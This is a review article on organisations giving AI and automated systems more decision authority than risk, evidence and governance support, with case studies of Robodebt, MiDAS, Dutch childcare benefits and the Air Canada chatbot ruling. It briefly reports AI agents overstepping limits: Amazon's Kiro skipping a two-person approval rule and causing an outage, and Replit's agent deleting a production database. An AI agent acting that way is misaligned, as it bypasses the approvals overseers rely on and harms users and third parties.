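# When organisations give AI systems more decision authority than risk, evidence and governance support: a review of documented cases

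## What it means to give an AI system too much authority

An organisation over-delegates to an AI system when it lets the system decide or act with less human control than the situation requires. This can happen when a welfare agency hands benefit calculations to software, a shop lets a chatbot settle complaints, or an engineering team lets a program change live systems. Whether the organisation has gone too far depends on how much harm a mistake could do, how good the evidence is that the system works, and how well the organisation can monitor the system, stop it and correct its errors.

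Engineers have argued since at least the 1970s about how much of a job to hand to a computer, and much of the vocabulary for discussing AI authority comes from them.

### Authority is not ability

An AI system is software that turns inputs into predictions, recommendations, decisions or actions. Organisations can also do damage by giving too much authority to much simpler software, such as a fixed formula that sends out debt notices.

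An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often many steps in a row. It might read a database, write a file and send a message before any person looks at the result. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 recorded incidents, looks at how much work a system does between one point of human involvement and the next, rather than sorting systems into agents and non-agents.

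Decision authority is what a system may decide or do without a person's approval, and delegation is the act of handing it over. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a job, and so involves accountability for the result. An organisation can give software authority just by changing a setting, but it can't hand over accountability that way. Nobody can discipline or sue a refund program, so unless a person in the organisation answers for what it does, no one will.

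Organisations can easily confuse an AI system's ability to do a task with permission to do it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, distinguishes capability, which is how well an agent performs on evaluations, from autonomy, which is how far it acts without the user. Most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, even though an organisation can learn little from a high score about how often the agent will stop and ask.

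An agent's authority also depends on the reach of its tools. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) follows earlier work in treating reach and autonomy as independent. An agent with few tools and no supervision has high autonomy but little reach, while one with broad access that keeps asking for feedback has wide reach but low autonomy. Security engineers' long-standing rule for reach is least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Wang and colleagues cite a case where that rule would have mattered. Amazon's coding agent Kiro had a bug to repair and worked with an engineer's high-level permissions. It skipped the rule that two people must approve a change to a live system, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours. Access of that kind gives an agent authority even if nobody has formally granted it.

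### Four authority levels

An AI system's authority level is how much decision authority it has. The four levels, from least to most, are advising, acting after approval, acting unless stopped, and acting alone. Suppose an online shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day and buys software to help with them.

| Authority level | What the software does with a request | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
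| Advises | Recommends a refund or a refusal | A clerk reads the request and decides |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the payment or the refusal, then waits | A clerk approves or rejects; until then nothing goes out |
| Acts unless stopped | Queues its decision and carries it out after four hours | A clerk may step in within the four hours; silence means yes |
| Acts alone | Pays or refuses at once | Staff see the logs, or the complaints, afterwards |

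The software can be identical in all four rows. What differs is a choice that the shop makes when it sets the thing up.

The increase in authority that probably matters most is from software that acts only after a person approves to software that acts unless a person stops it. When staff are too busy to review refund decisions, the first kind delays refunds, while the second issues refusals that nobody has read.

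An organisation can also report a level that implies more human control than it has. Human review is a person's check of a system's proposal or action, before or after it takes effect, and the first three rows all leave room for it. But if the shop has two clerks, each working eight hours without a break, they have 57,600 seconds for 2,000 requests, or just under 29 seconds each. Clerks working at that pace are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They keep formal authority, which is the right to decide, but may lose real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Tomašev and colleagues use a term from management research, span of control, for the underlying limit, and ask how many agents one human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The shop has not asked this about its clerks,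 and its software comes close to acting alone even though it officially acts only after approval.

Other scales divide the range differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The agent contacts the approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, and the framework lists "meaningless approvals" as an open design problem at that level. The observer can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, has four levels and gives automated credit lending as an example of a system that people can still correct afterwards. If nobody can override the credit decision, the catalogue places the same system at its top level, "human-out-of-the-loop".

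Records of real cases would rarely support a scale finer than four steps, though one would be useful. Even a good inquiry report or court ruling gives only about enough detail for four. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports seldom describe approval requirements or background execution consistently enough for detailed coding, so they used only two bands, low and high autonomy.

### Where the levels come from

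The idea began with research on remote undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of these vehicles, which had sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and fully autonomous robots did not exist. The compromise was supervisory control, in which the computer runs on its own for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and steps in when needed.

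The scale that engineers took from this work has ten steps. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer acts and ignores the person. Two of the middle steps are recognisable in the refund example. In one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and in the other it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it goes ahead.

A scale of this kind describes an arrangement but does not show whether it is sensible. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions a designer should automate, and how far. They split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. The shop could fully automate the search for order history and still leave the choice of action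 to a clerk.

They also gave criteria for choosing a level of automation. The primary criteria concern operators' mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and the risks that follow from its decisions and actions, so a designer has to justify the chosen level on these grounds.

EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University that notes several complaints about levels of automation, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. That complaint is correct. An investigator who knows that the refund software acted alone still has to establish whether the finance director ordered it, a contractor left it on by default, or a manager found out in March and did nothing.

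### What has to support a grant

An organisation over-delegates when it gives an AI system, or lets it keep, a higher level of authority than risk, evidence and governance support at the time.

**Risk** has three parts: how severe a mistake is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending the email outside the company, deleting the database or executing a trade as irreversible. They argue for stricter limits on authority over irreversible actions. Software differs most from staff in scale. A clerk who misremembers the returns policy mishandles her own queue until a colleague notices, while a program that handles 2,000 requests a day would apply the same mistake to 14,000 in a week.

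**Evidence** here means evidence that the system is reliable in the setting where it will work, with its actual customers and data. A benchmark score is weak evidence, and so is a vendor's test on clean data from another shop. Some errors are also much harder to see than others. If the refund software wrongly pays out, the loss appears in the accounts, but if it wrongly refuses, the shop finds out only when the customer complains, and many won't. A shop that relies on complaint counts will therefore underestimate how often its system errs, especially when the errors harm customers. Tomašev and colleagues describe the goal as trust calibration, which means matching the trust placed in a system to its true capabilities, and they warn that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are factually wrong.

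**Governance maturity** is how far an organisation has a named owner for the system, monitoring, a working way to stop it, and a way for those affected to appeal. A stop button can't be relied on if nobody has tested it, or if only an absent contractor can press it. Similarly, the main finding of Wang and colleagues is that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends critically on how the organisation has deployed it, not only on the underlying model.

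The weakest of the three sets the limit. Number the levels from 1 (advises) to 4 (acts alone), and let R, E and G be the highest level that risk, evidence and governance would each allow. The highest level that the organisation can defend is then

L = min(R, E, G)

and over-delegation exists when the actual level is above L. Say the shop's refunds are all under £20 and easy to correct, so that risk alone would permit level 4. Three months of checked decisions support level 3. But the system has no owner, and a refused customer has nobody to write to, so governance supports only level 2. The limit is 2. If the shop lets the software act alone it has over-delegated by two steps, and its good test results do not change that.

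How much evidence (E) and governance (G) is enough depends on the stakes, so both have to be set for the specific task. A decision about a £5 voucher, for instance, may not need an appeals process. But under the rule, a surplus in one support cannot make up for a shortfall in another. For example, 99% accuracy does not help a customer who is in the remaining 1% and cannot reach a human being.

The numbers are judgements, and two careful people could easily differ by a step on the same case. A verdict of over-delegation is therefore safest where the gap is wide or where the organisation's own staff said at the time that the support was missing.

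The words "or continued" also matter because the shop may have started in good faith on decent evidence. If a report in March then shows that the software refuses valid claims from one group of customers, leaving it on in April is a new decision, and the evidence now includes the March report.

### Misuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, used different terms for a person's failure and an organisation's. They defined "misuse" as overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. They also described "disuse", the neglect of automation that would have helped, often because it has given too many false alarms. "Abuse", which need not involve malice, occurs when designers automate functions and managers put the automation in place without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator is left with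 whatever tasks the machine does not do.

Over-delegation by an organisation is a wider version of what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. They were concerned with people who operate machines, but a benefits agency or a bank can also fail people who never touch the system and may not know it exists.

The counterpart of misuse is individual-use failure, which is harm from one person's reliance on an AI tool when the organisation gave the tool no authority of its own. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) mentions the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six non-existent citations from a language model. Nobody had authorised the model to file anything; the lawyers believed its answers and signed the brief. The paper also gives medical examples of individual overreliance and institutional failure: a doctor who follows an incorrect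 AI diagnosis, and a hospital system that introduces AI diagnostics without adequate protocols for verifying them.

The two kinds of failure reinforce each other, though. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can promote misuse, as in the case of the refund clerks. A manager who allows 29 seconds per request almost guarantees that the clerks will over-rely on the software. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly argue that organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative signal to staff that checking is unnecessary. When an organisation blames a careless reviewer, the first thing to check is the reviewer's workload.

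### Questions to put to every case

Applying all this to a real event takes facts of a fairly specific kind. The same questions serve for a government benefits program and a coding agent:

1. What could the system decide or do alone? The permissions and defaults count here, more than the official description.
2. Who granted that authority, or knew about it and let it stand?
3. What did the organisation know about the system's errors, and when?
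4. Which check existed, and did it work?
5. Who suffered harm, and could they appeal?
6. What changed afterwards?

The fifth question requires distinguishing realised harm, which a real party suffered, from harm that a test showed was possible. Both are worth knowing about. The victim of realised harm is often not the user, and Wang and colleagues compare three incidents to show this. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly sent declarations of love to a journalist, who could close the window. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. In the third incident, the people who lost access to the Amazon cloud service had never dealt with the agent involved.

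Companies withdraw AI systems after bad press for many reasons, so a withdrawal alone does not show that the original grant of authority was unreasonable. It is stronger evidence when the organisation says which control was missing and adds it.

### Why the outcome does not settle it

Hindsight bias is the habit of judging a past decision by its outcome instead of by what people knew when they made it. It leads people to condemn reasonable delegation that ended badly and to approve excessive delegation that happened to end well.

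An organisation can give an AI system an appropriate amount of authority even if the resulting errors look bad. For example, a shop might test its software thoroughly in its own setting, find that it gets one request in a thousand wrong, and hire someone who can correct any error within a day of a complaint. At 2,000 requests a day, the software will still make two errors a day, or 730 a year. On these facts the shop did not over-delegate, because it knew the error rate, the errors were small and it could reverse them.

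A bad decision to grant authority can look good. Suppose another shop switches on untested software, lets it act alone and assigns nobody to watch it. If the chance of a serious fault is 5% in any month, independently of other months, the chance of a fault-free first year is 0.95^12, or about 54%. More than half of the shops this reckless would finish the year without a serious fault, and some of their managers would conclude that the people who worried were wrong.

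Incident data also suggest that a failure does not prove the level of autonomy was too high. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into twelve types of failure and found all twelve at both low and high autonomy. Systems that only advise also fail. Good performance does not prove that the level was appropriate either. In some of the high-autonomy incidents, supervision lapsed while the system still performed as expected, and nobody has a reason to check for such lapses when the system is working.

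So the verdict has to rest on the state of knowledge at the time of the grant, and that requires documents.

### Which cases count

A case is evidence about over-delegation if an organisation granted or tolerated the AI system's authority and if a traceable record shows what the organisation knew.

The first condition excludes the lawyers who filed invented citations, unless their firm had told staff to file the model's work unchecked. It also excludes the Bing episode, because the chatbot had no authority over the journalist's affairs. The word "tolerated" extends the condition to a common situation in which nobody formally decided anything, such as when an employee connects an agent to the customer database and the manager hears about it but lets the connection stay.

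The second condition excludes viral screenshots and anonymous stories, some of which are no doubt true. An inquiry report, a ruling, a company's own account of what happened or a developer's published test can all qualify if a reader can trace the claim to someone in a position to know. This skews the collection towards public bodies that faced inquiries and companies whose customers took them to court. It misses firms that quietly refunded everyone and switched the system off, because they left nothing to examine.

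## Public inquiries into automated government decisions

A public inquiry can make officials hand over their emails and explain them under oath, so it leaves the best record of what an organisation knew when it gave a system authority. Governments seldom open one, but three failures in benefit systems have produced records of this kind, of uneven quality. A royal commission examined Robodebt in Australia, state auditors, agency reviewers and judges reviewed MiDAS in Michigan, and two parliamentary committees and the privacy regulator investigated the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands.

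### Robodebt: an average used as proof

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services demanded money back from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The department's successor, Services Australia, lists four official versions of the scheme: a manual process in 2015, the Online Compliance Intervention, and two later rebrandings.

Australian law bases a recipient's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, so recipients report their income every fortnight. Employers report to the tax office, and their figures often cover a whole year. When the two sets of figures differed and the recipient did not explain the difference, Robodebt's software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated each share as the recipient's income for that fortnight.

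This example of what goes wrong uses an invented worker and simplified, invented benefit rules. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar a recipient earns above A$200 in that fortnight. Over one year, the worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, claiming nothing, and has no work for the other 13, claiming the full benefit. She reports everything correctly. Her employer's total for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

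| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Benefit paid | Averaged income | Benefit due on the average | Supposed overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | none | A$1,000 | no claim to check | none |
| 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$600 | A$1,000 | A$200 | A$400 |

She owes nothing, but the system calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, a total debt of A$5,200. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the demand to A$5,720.

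The same formula gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are the people likely to need welfare for part of a year.

### The checks that the department removed

Officers had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), they manually reviewed about 20,000 files with mismatches a year, choosing those most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the mismatch, required the employer to give more specific payment information.

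Robodebt left recipients to check the income figures themselves. They received a letter with a gross income figure and a period, and if they could not disprove the figure, the system averaged it and raised a debt. The department left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. It could ask about income from five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

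In this version, nobody in the department had to approve a debt. Recipients could stop one by finding their old payslips, but those who had moved house and never saw the letter would not know to do this, so in practice the system raised debts without a human check.

The department had reason to expect that many recipients would not respond. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% did not, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Commission's report, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released. The overview on barnoldlaw records that by late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging.

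The department reported that about 80% of the letters from the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and it rejected critics' view that the other 20% were errors. But people who never answered their letters could also end up with a debt, so the 80% figure was not evidence that the debts were correct.

### What officials knew, and when

The Royal Commission could reconstruct the warnings almost month by month. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind it. The dates below come from barnoldlaw's overview and the summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

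| Date | What officials had in front of them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | An analysis by Human Services in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from debts that staff had worked out by hand | Continued to develop the plan |
| Late 2014 | Advice from Social Services' own lawyers that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Continued to develop the plan |
| February 2015 | A brief to the minister which noted that the plan would need new legislation | Sent Cabinet a proposal in March that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary |
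| March 2017 | A tribunal decision that averaging could not prove a debt | Did not appeal, and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Draft advice from the law firm Clayton Utz that the method was not permissible | Never had the draft finalised |
| March 2019 | Advice from the government's solicitors that the method had no statutory basis | Asked for another opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General's advice that averaged data alone could not support a debt | Ended the practice in November |

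The debts counted in the 95% figure differed from the manually calculated ones, but they were not necessarily false, and some of the differences may have been small. But Human Services had compared its method with the existing one before it asked for approval, and the results were very poor.

If the weakest support sets the limit, the evidence justified level 1 at most for Robodebt, where a mismatch prompts an officer to open the file. Officers had worked roughly that way before, but the department went to level 4. This verdict depends very little on hindsight, because the gap is three levels and government lawyers had objected in writing before the launch.

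Outside checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into the scheme in early 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with the false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the process. The Ombudsman's report in April found that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited it against critics from then on. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, had been raising concerns within the department since early 2016. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who, the Commission found, failed to engage with what she said.

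In early 2017 the minister lowered the system's authority by requiring a manual step before it could calculate a debt by averaging. This nominally moved the scheme from acting alone towards acting after approval. It did not fix the problem, and averaging was still used in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the next three financial years. In its response to the Commission, the Australian Government noted that most people were targeted after early 2017, citing 681,292 reviews under the version that began then. A clerk who checks that the software has divided by 26 correctly will still approve a false debt. The four authority levels are designed for tasks that are legitimate in the first place, and they include no step for dealing with a method that nobody should have used.

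### Courts, refunds and findings

Two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first woman's debt, which avoided a ruling on averaging. The second woman, Deanna Amato, settled her case that November, and the court declared that averaged income data could not establish a debt. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged income data alone. Recipients filed a class action the same day.

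In 2020 the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day set for trial, and the Federal Court approved the settlement, which included A$112 million in compensation, in 2021. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but the Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of about A$565 million.

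The Robodebt Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. In July 2023 it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and it referred six people to the national anti-corruption body in a sealed chapter.

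The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports the outcome of those referrals. The Commission found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. A general manager at Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and a deputy secretary at Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct and referred nobody to prosecutors.

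Claimants went back to court with evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Reform of automated decisions has been slower than reform of administrative procedures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and published business rules. It also recommends a body that can audit such systems. The government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. The Commission counts 57 because it includes an unnumbered final call to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that shields Cabinet documents. Without that repeal, the public will probably need another inquiry to see papers like the misleading Cabinet proposal of 2015. According to the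 National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework for automated decisions in November 2024, and an amended Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose some automated decisions in their privacy policies from December 2026.

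### Does a division sum belong in a review of AI?

Robodebt's software averaged employer-reported income using simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Iyer (2026) acknowledges this in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, but uses the case as an example of a downstream automated process treating an estimate as a fact. Iyer expects the same failure when one team's AI model feeds another team's software. This prediction is sensible, but it comes from a single independent researcher.

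A more serious objection is that Robodebt was a bad policy that software happened to carry out. The 2015 version involved staff and also relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond, so people can cause the same harm manually.

Human staff cannot easily repeat an error 20,000 times a week. The Robodebt Royal Commission found that the savings depended on reducing, and preferably removing, human involvement at the department's end. Automation also removed many of the people best placed to notice the errors. Colleen Taylor, a department employee, became suspicious because her job required her to look at files.

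Robodebt is therefore useful here as evidence about who granted the system its authority, what they knew and why nobody withdrew that authority. It provides no evidence about problems specific to learned models, such as behaviour that changes after an update or a score that nobody can explain.

### MiDAS: automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

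A finding of fraud is a claim about intent, and software that detects a mismatch between an employer's records and a worker's hasn't shown that the worker lied. According to claimants in later lawsuits, MiDAS sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not reply within ten days. Some also alleged that it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, which is Robodebt's error on a smaller scale. Michigan law at the time allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so a supposed overpayment of $2,000 could become a demand for $10,000.

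Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, some of which the state later reviewed. The most exact figures come from a union newspaper article, Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), which reported that reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases they examined (93%). The Associated Press (2017) gave the same rate and specified that it applied to determinations made by the computer system.

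The 93% is correct for that batch, but people often quote it as the error rate for the whole episode. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers another group of about 28,000 cases, where reviewers had reversed 47.5% of those they had reached that year. WKAR (2017) reported that by August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, or roughly 70%. That is probably the fairest figure for the period as a whole, and it is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud.

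The larger review covered 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed, and most of those fraud findings were wrong. This matters because the earlier evidence came from appeals, which could make the system look worse than it was, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) relays a state auditor's finding that fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, so many of those who did not appeal may never have had a fair chance to.

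Besides imposing fines, the state garnished wages, took tax refunds and brought criminal charges, which it dropped against 186 people in July 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) announced refunds of more than $20.8 million that the state had wrongly collected. A separate $20 million settlement in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency came in October 2022, after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process.

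MiDAS operated without human review at least until autumn 2015, when the agency said that employees would start to double-check its findings. This was too much authority, because an accusation of fraud that carries a fourfold penalty and possible prosecution needs a person's approval even when the software has a good record, and MiDAS had a very bad one. The Michigan record contains much less evidence than the Australian one about who chose this setting and what they had heard about errors, because the reviewers' task was to correct cases, not to reconstruct the decision to launch. It is therefore hard to show that any particular official over-delegated, although the case against the agency is strong.

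The agency's troubles continued after it increased manual review. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported on a later audit, covering 2020 to 2022, which found that the agency had closed nearly all of 300,000 fraud referrals after a manual review. About 800,000 fraud investigations were still open in December 2022, and the agency had not made the related payments in nearly 80% of them. Some of these claims were no doubt fraudulent, but honest claimants also went unpaid, without an accusation they could answer.

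### Dutch childcare benefits: a model that chose files

The Dutch tax administration paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, trained on earlier cases, to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed those that scored highest. The model used Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

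Unlike Robodebt or MiDAS, the model used machine learning. It also had far less authority than either, because it selected files and a person decided what to do next.

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share might have to return the whole year's benefit, which could ruin a family. For example, if a family received €12,000 and could not document €300 of its own contribution, the all-or-nothing rule reclaimed the full €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed some hundreds of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary payment plans.

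The model was not the main cause in one of the best-known groups of cases. A team of fraud investigators suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven, and in 2014 the tax administration stopped its clients' benefits all at once, without first checking each family. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 of those families.

Two hypothetical changes suggest that the model explains a good deal about which families suffered but rather little about how badly. If a lottery had replaced the model, with the same number of reviews, the same officials and the same recovery rule, roughly as many families would have faced ruin, assuming that families picked at random had gaps in their paperwork about as often. Those families would, however, have been a more even cross-section of the country. If the model had stayed but the recovery rule had been proportionate, a wrongly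 selected family would have lost some evenings to paperwork and perhaps a few hundred euros.

This reasoning may understate the model's role. Officials knew that a file had come to them because of a high score, but not what had produced the score. Giving a reviewer a score without reasons encourages them to look for guilt, which makes automation bias more likely. It is also hard to tell from the public record how many of the families came through the model, how many through the fraud team and how many through routine checks.

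In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee found fault with ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the administrative courts. The government resigned the next month. A second committee published a broader report on fraud policy in 2024. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

This is only partly a case of over-delegation, because most of the damage came from people using their own authority badly. The tax administration gave the model only the lowest level of authority, but even that was too much, since the administration had no lawful basis for using a nationality indicator and its officials could not question the scores.

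### The three authority levels side by side

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Division of a yearly total | Record matching and response deadlines | Model that learned from past cases |
| What it did without approval | Raised debts, with a penalty | Found people guilty of fraud | Selected files for review |
| Authority level | Acts alone; nearer to acting after approval from 2017 | Acts alone, until staff checks in 2015 | Advises |
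| Best evidence of error | Comparison with manual debts in 2014; the court's declaration in 2019 | State review of more than 62,000 cases | Regulator's finding of discrimination |
| How far its authority explains the harm | Largely, together with an unlawful rule | Largely | In part; mainly who came under scrutiny |

In these three cases, the simpler software had more authority. With so few cases that may be chance, but it has a plausible explanation. Officials can feel that they understand a division sum and see no need to test it, whereas a learned model at least looks like something an expert should check.

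Harm did not rise with the level of authority across the three systems. The Dutch model had the least authority, yet it was part of the scandal that brought down a government. In all three cases, an agency put the burden of proof on people who often lacked the documents, and treated a failure to respond or provide proof as grounds to take money. The authority levels do not measure how much work a decision creates for other people.

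### How far to trust an inquiry

An inquiry is distinctive because it can compel evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, gathering evidence that no journalist or academic could have assembled.

The Commission also obtained drafts, which were more informative than the finished documents. The Cabinet proposal of March 2015 stated that nothing would change in how the department assessed income, which could be mistaken for a careless error if read alone. The summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes earlier versions, including one from which a manager had removed every reference to "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" after lawyers objected to them. The same manager had sent the lawyers' objections to two colleagues and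 told them "DO NOT FORWARD". With this evidence, the Commission could then ask him about it under oath.

Nor could hindsight have coloured legal advice that lawyers wrote in 2014.

Forcing people to give evidence can help an inquiry establish what happened, but it may not help secure a conviction. The National Anti-Corruption Commission explained that key admissions in its investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings, so it could establish serious corrupt conduct on the balance of probabilities and still have too little evidence for a prosecution.

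Findings about individuals are also less certain than findings about the system. The Royal Commission concluded that the head of Human Services knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that two senior officials at Social Services had misled the Ombudsman. The later investigation, which started from the same documents and questioned witnesses again, found corrupt conduct by only one of those three. The two bodies applied different legal tests, so their findings do not directly contradict each other. Lawyers can argue for years about what an official was thinking in 2015, but nobody disputes that averaging produced false debts.

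A large inquiry may also fail to establish how often a system was wrong, and an administrative review can be better evidence of that than a royal commission. Michigan has an error rate because it reopened its cases one at a time. Australia refunded averaged debts as a group, without reviewing each one. This was quicker and kinder to the people who had paid them, but nobody can now say exactly what share of the debts was wrong.

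No inquiry can supply a comparison group. Governments investigate disasters, and often only when it suits them. Australia's Royal Commission followed a change of government and reported eight years after Cabinet had approved the scheme. Tax and welfare agencies run many other automated calculations, and most have never had an inquiry, either because they work acceptably or because the people they harm have not attracted attention. Three failures would be a rate of one in ten if there were 30 comparable systems, but one in a thousand if there were 3,000. The inquiry reports give no way to choose between these rates.

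## Court, tribunal and regulator rulings

A court examines an AI system only when somebody sues over it. Judges then ask whether the organisation broke a promise, a statute or a duty of care, and seldom whether it gave software too much authority. Facts about that authority emerge incidentally, and how far to trust them depends on the stage the case has reached.

A complaint is one side's account. A judge who refuses to dismiss it assumes the account is true and decides only that, if so, the law may have been broken. The allegations become findings when a court, tribunal or regulator rules on the evidence, which has happened in two of these five cases.

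| Case | System | Stage | Facts about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Airline's website chatbot | Decided, February 2024 | Findings |
| American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities | ChatGPT | Decided, May 2026 | Findings |
| Federal Trade Commission v. Rite Aid | Facial recognition in shops | Settlement filed with the complaint, December 2023 | Allegations, which the company disputes |
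| Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth | nH Predict, a tool for care after a hospital stay | Before trial | Allegations |
| Mobley v. Workday | Screening of job applicants | Before trial | Allegations |

### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a chatbot's promise

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The website's chatbot wrote that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the same message linked to a page with a rule against requests after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the full price, applied for the discount within a week and did not get it.

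In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not refund the difference, so Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on its website, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced. Rivers, who decided the case, called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it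 came from a static page or a chatbot, and he saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

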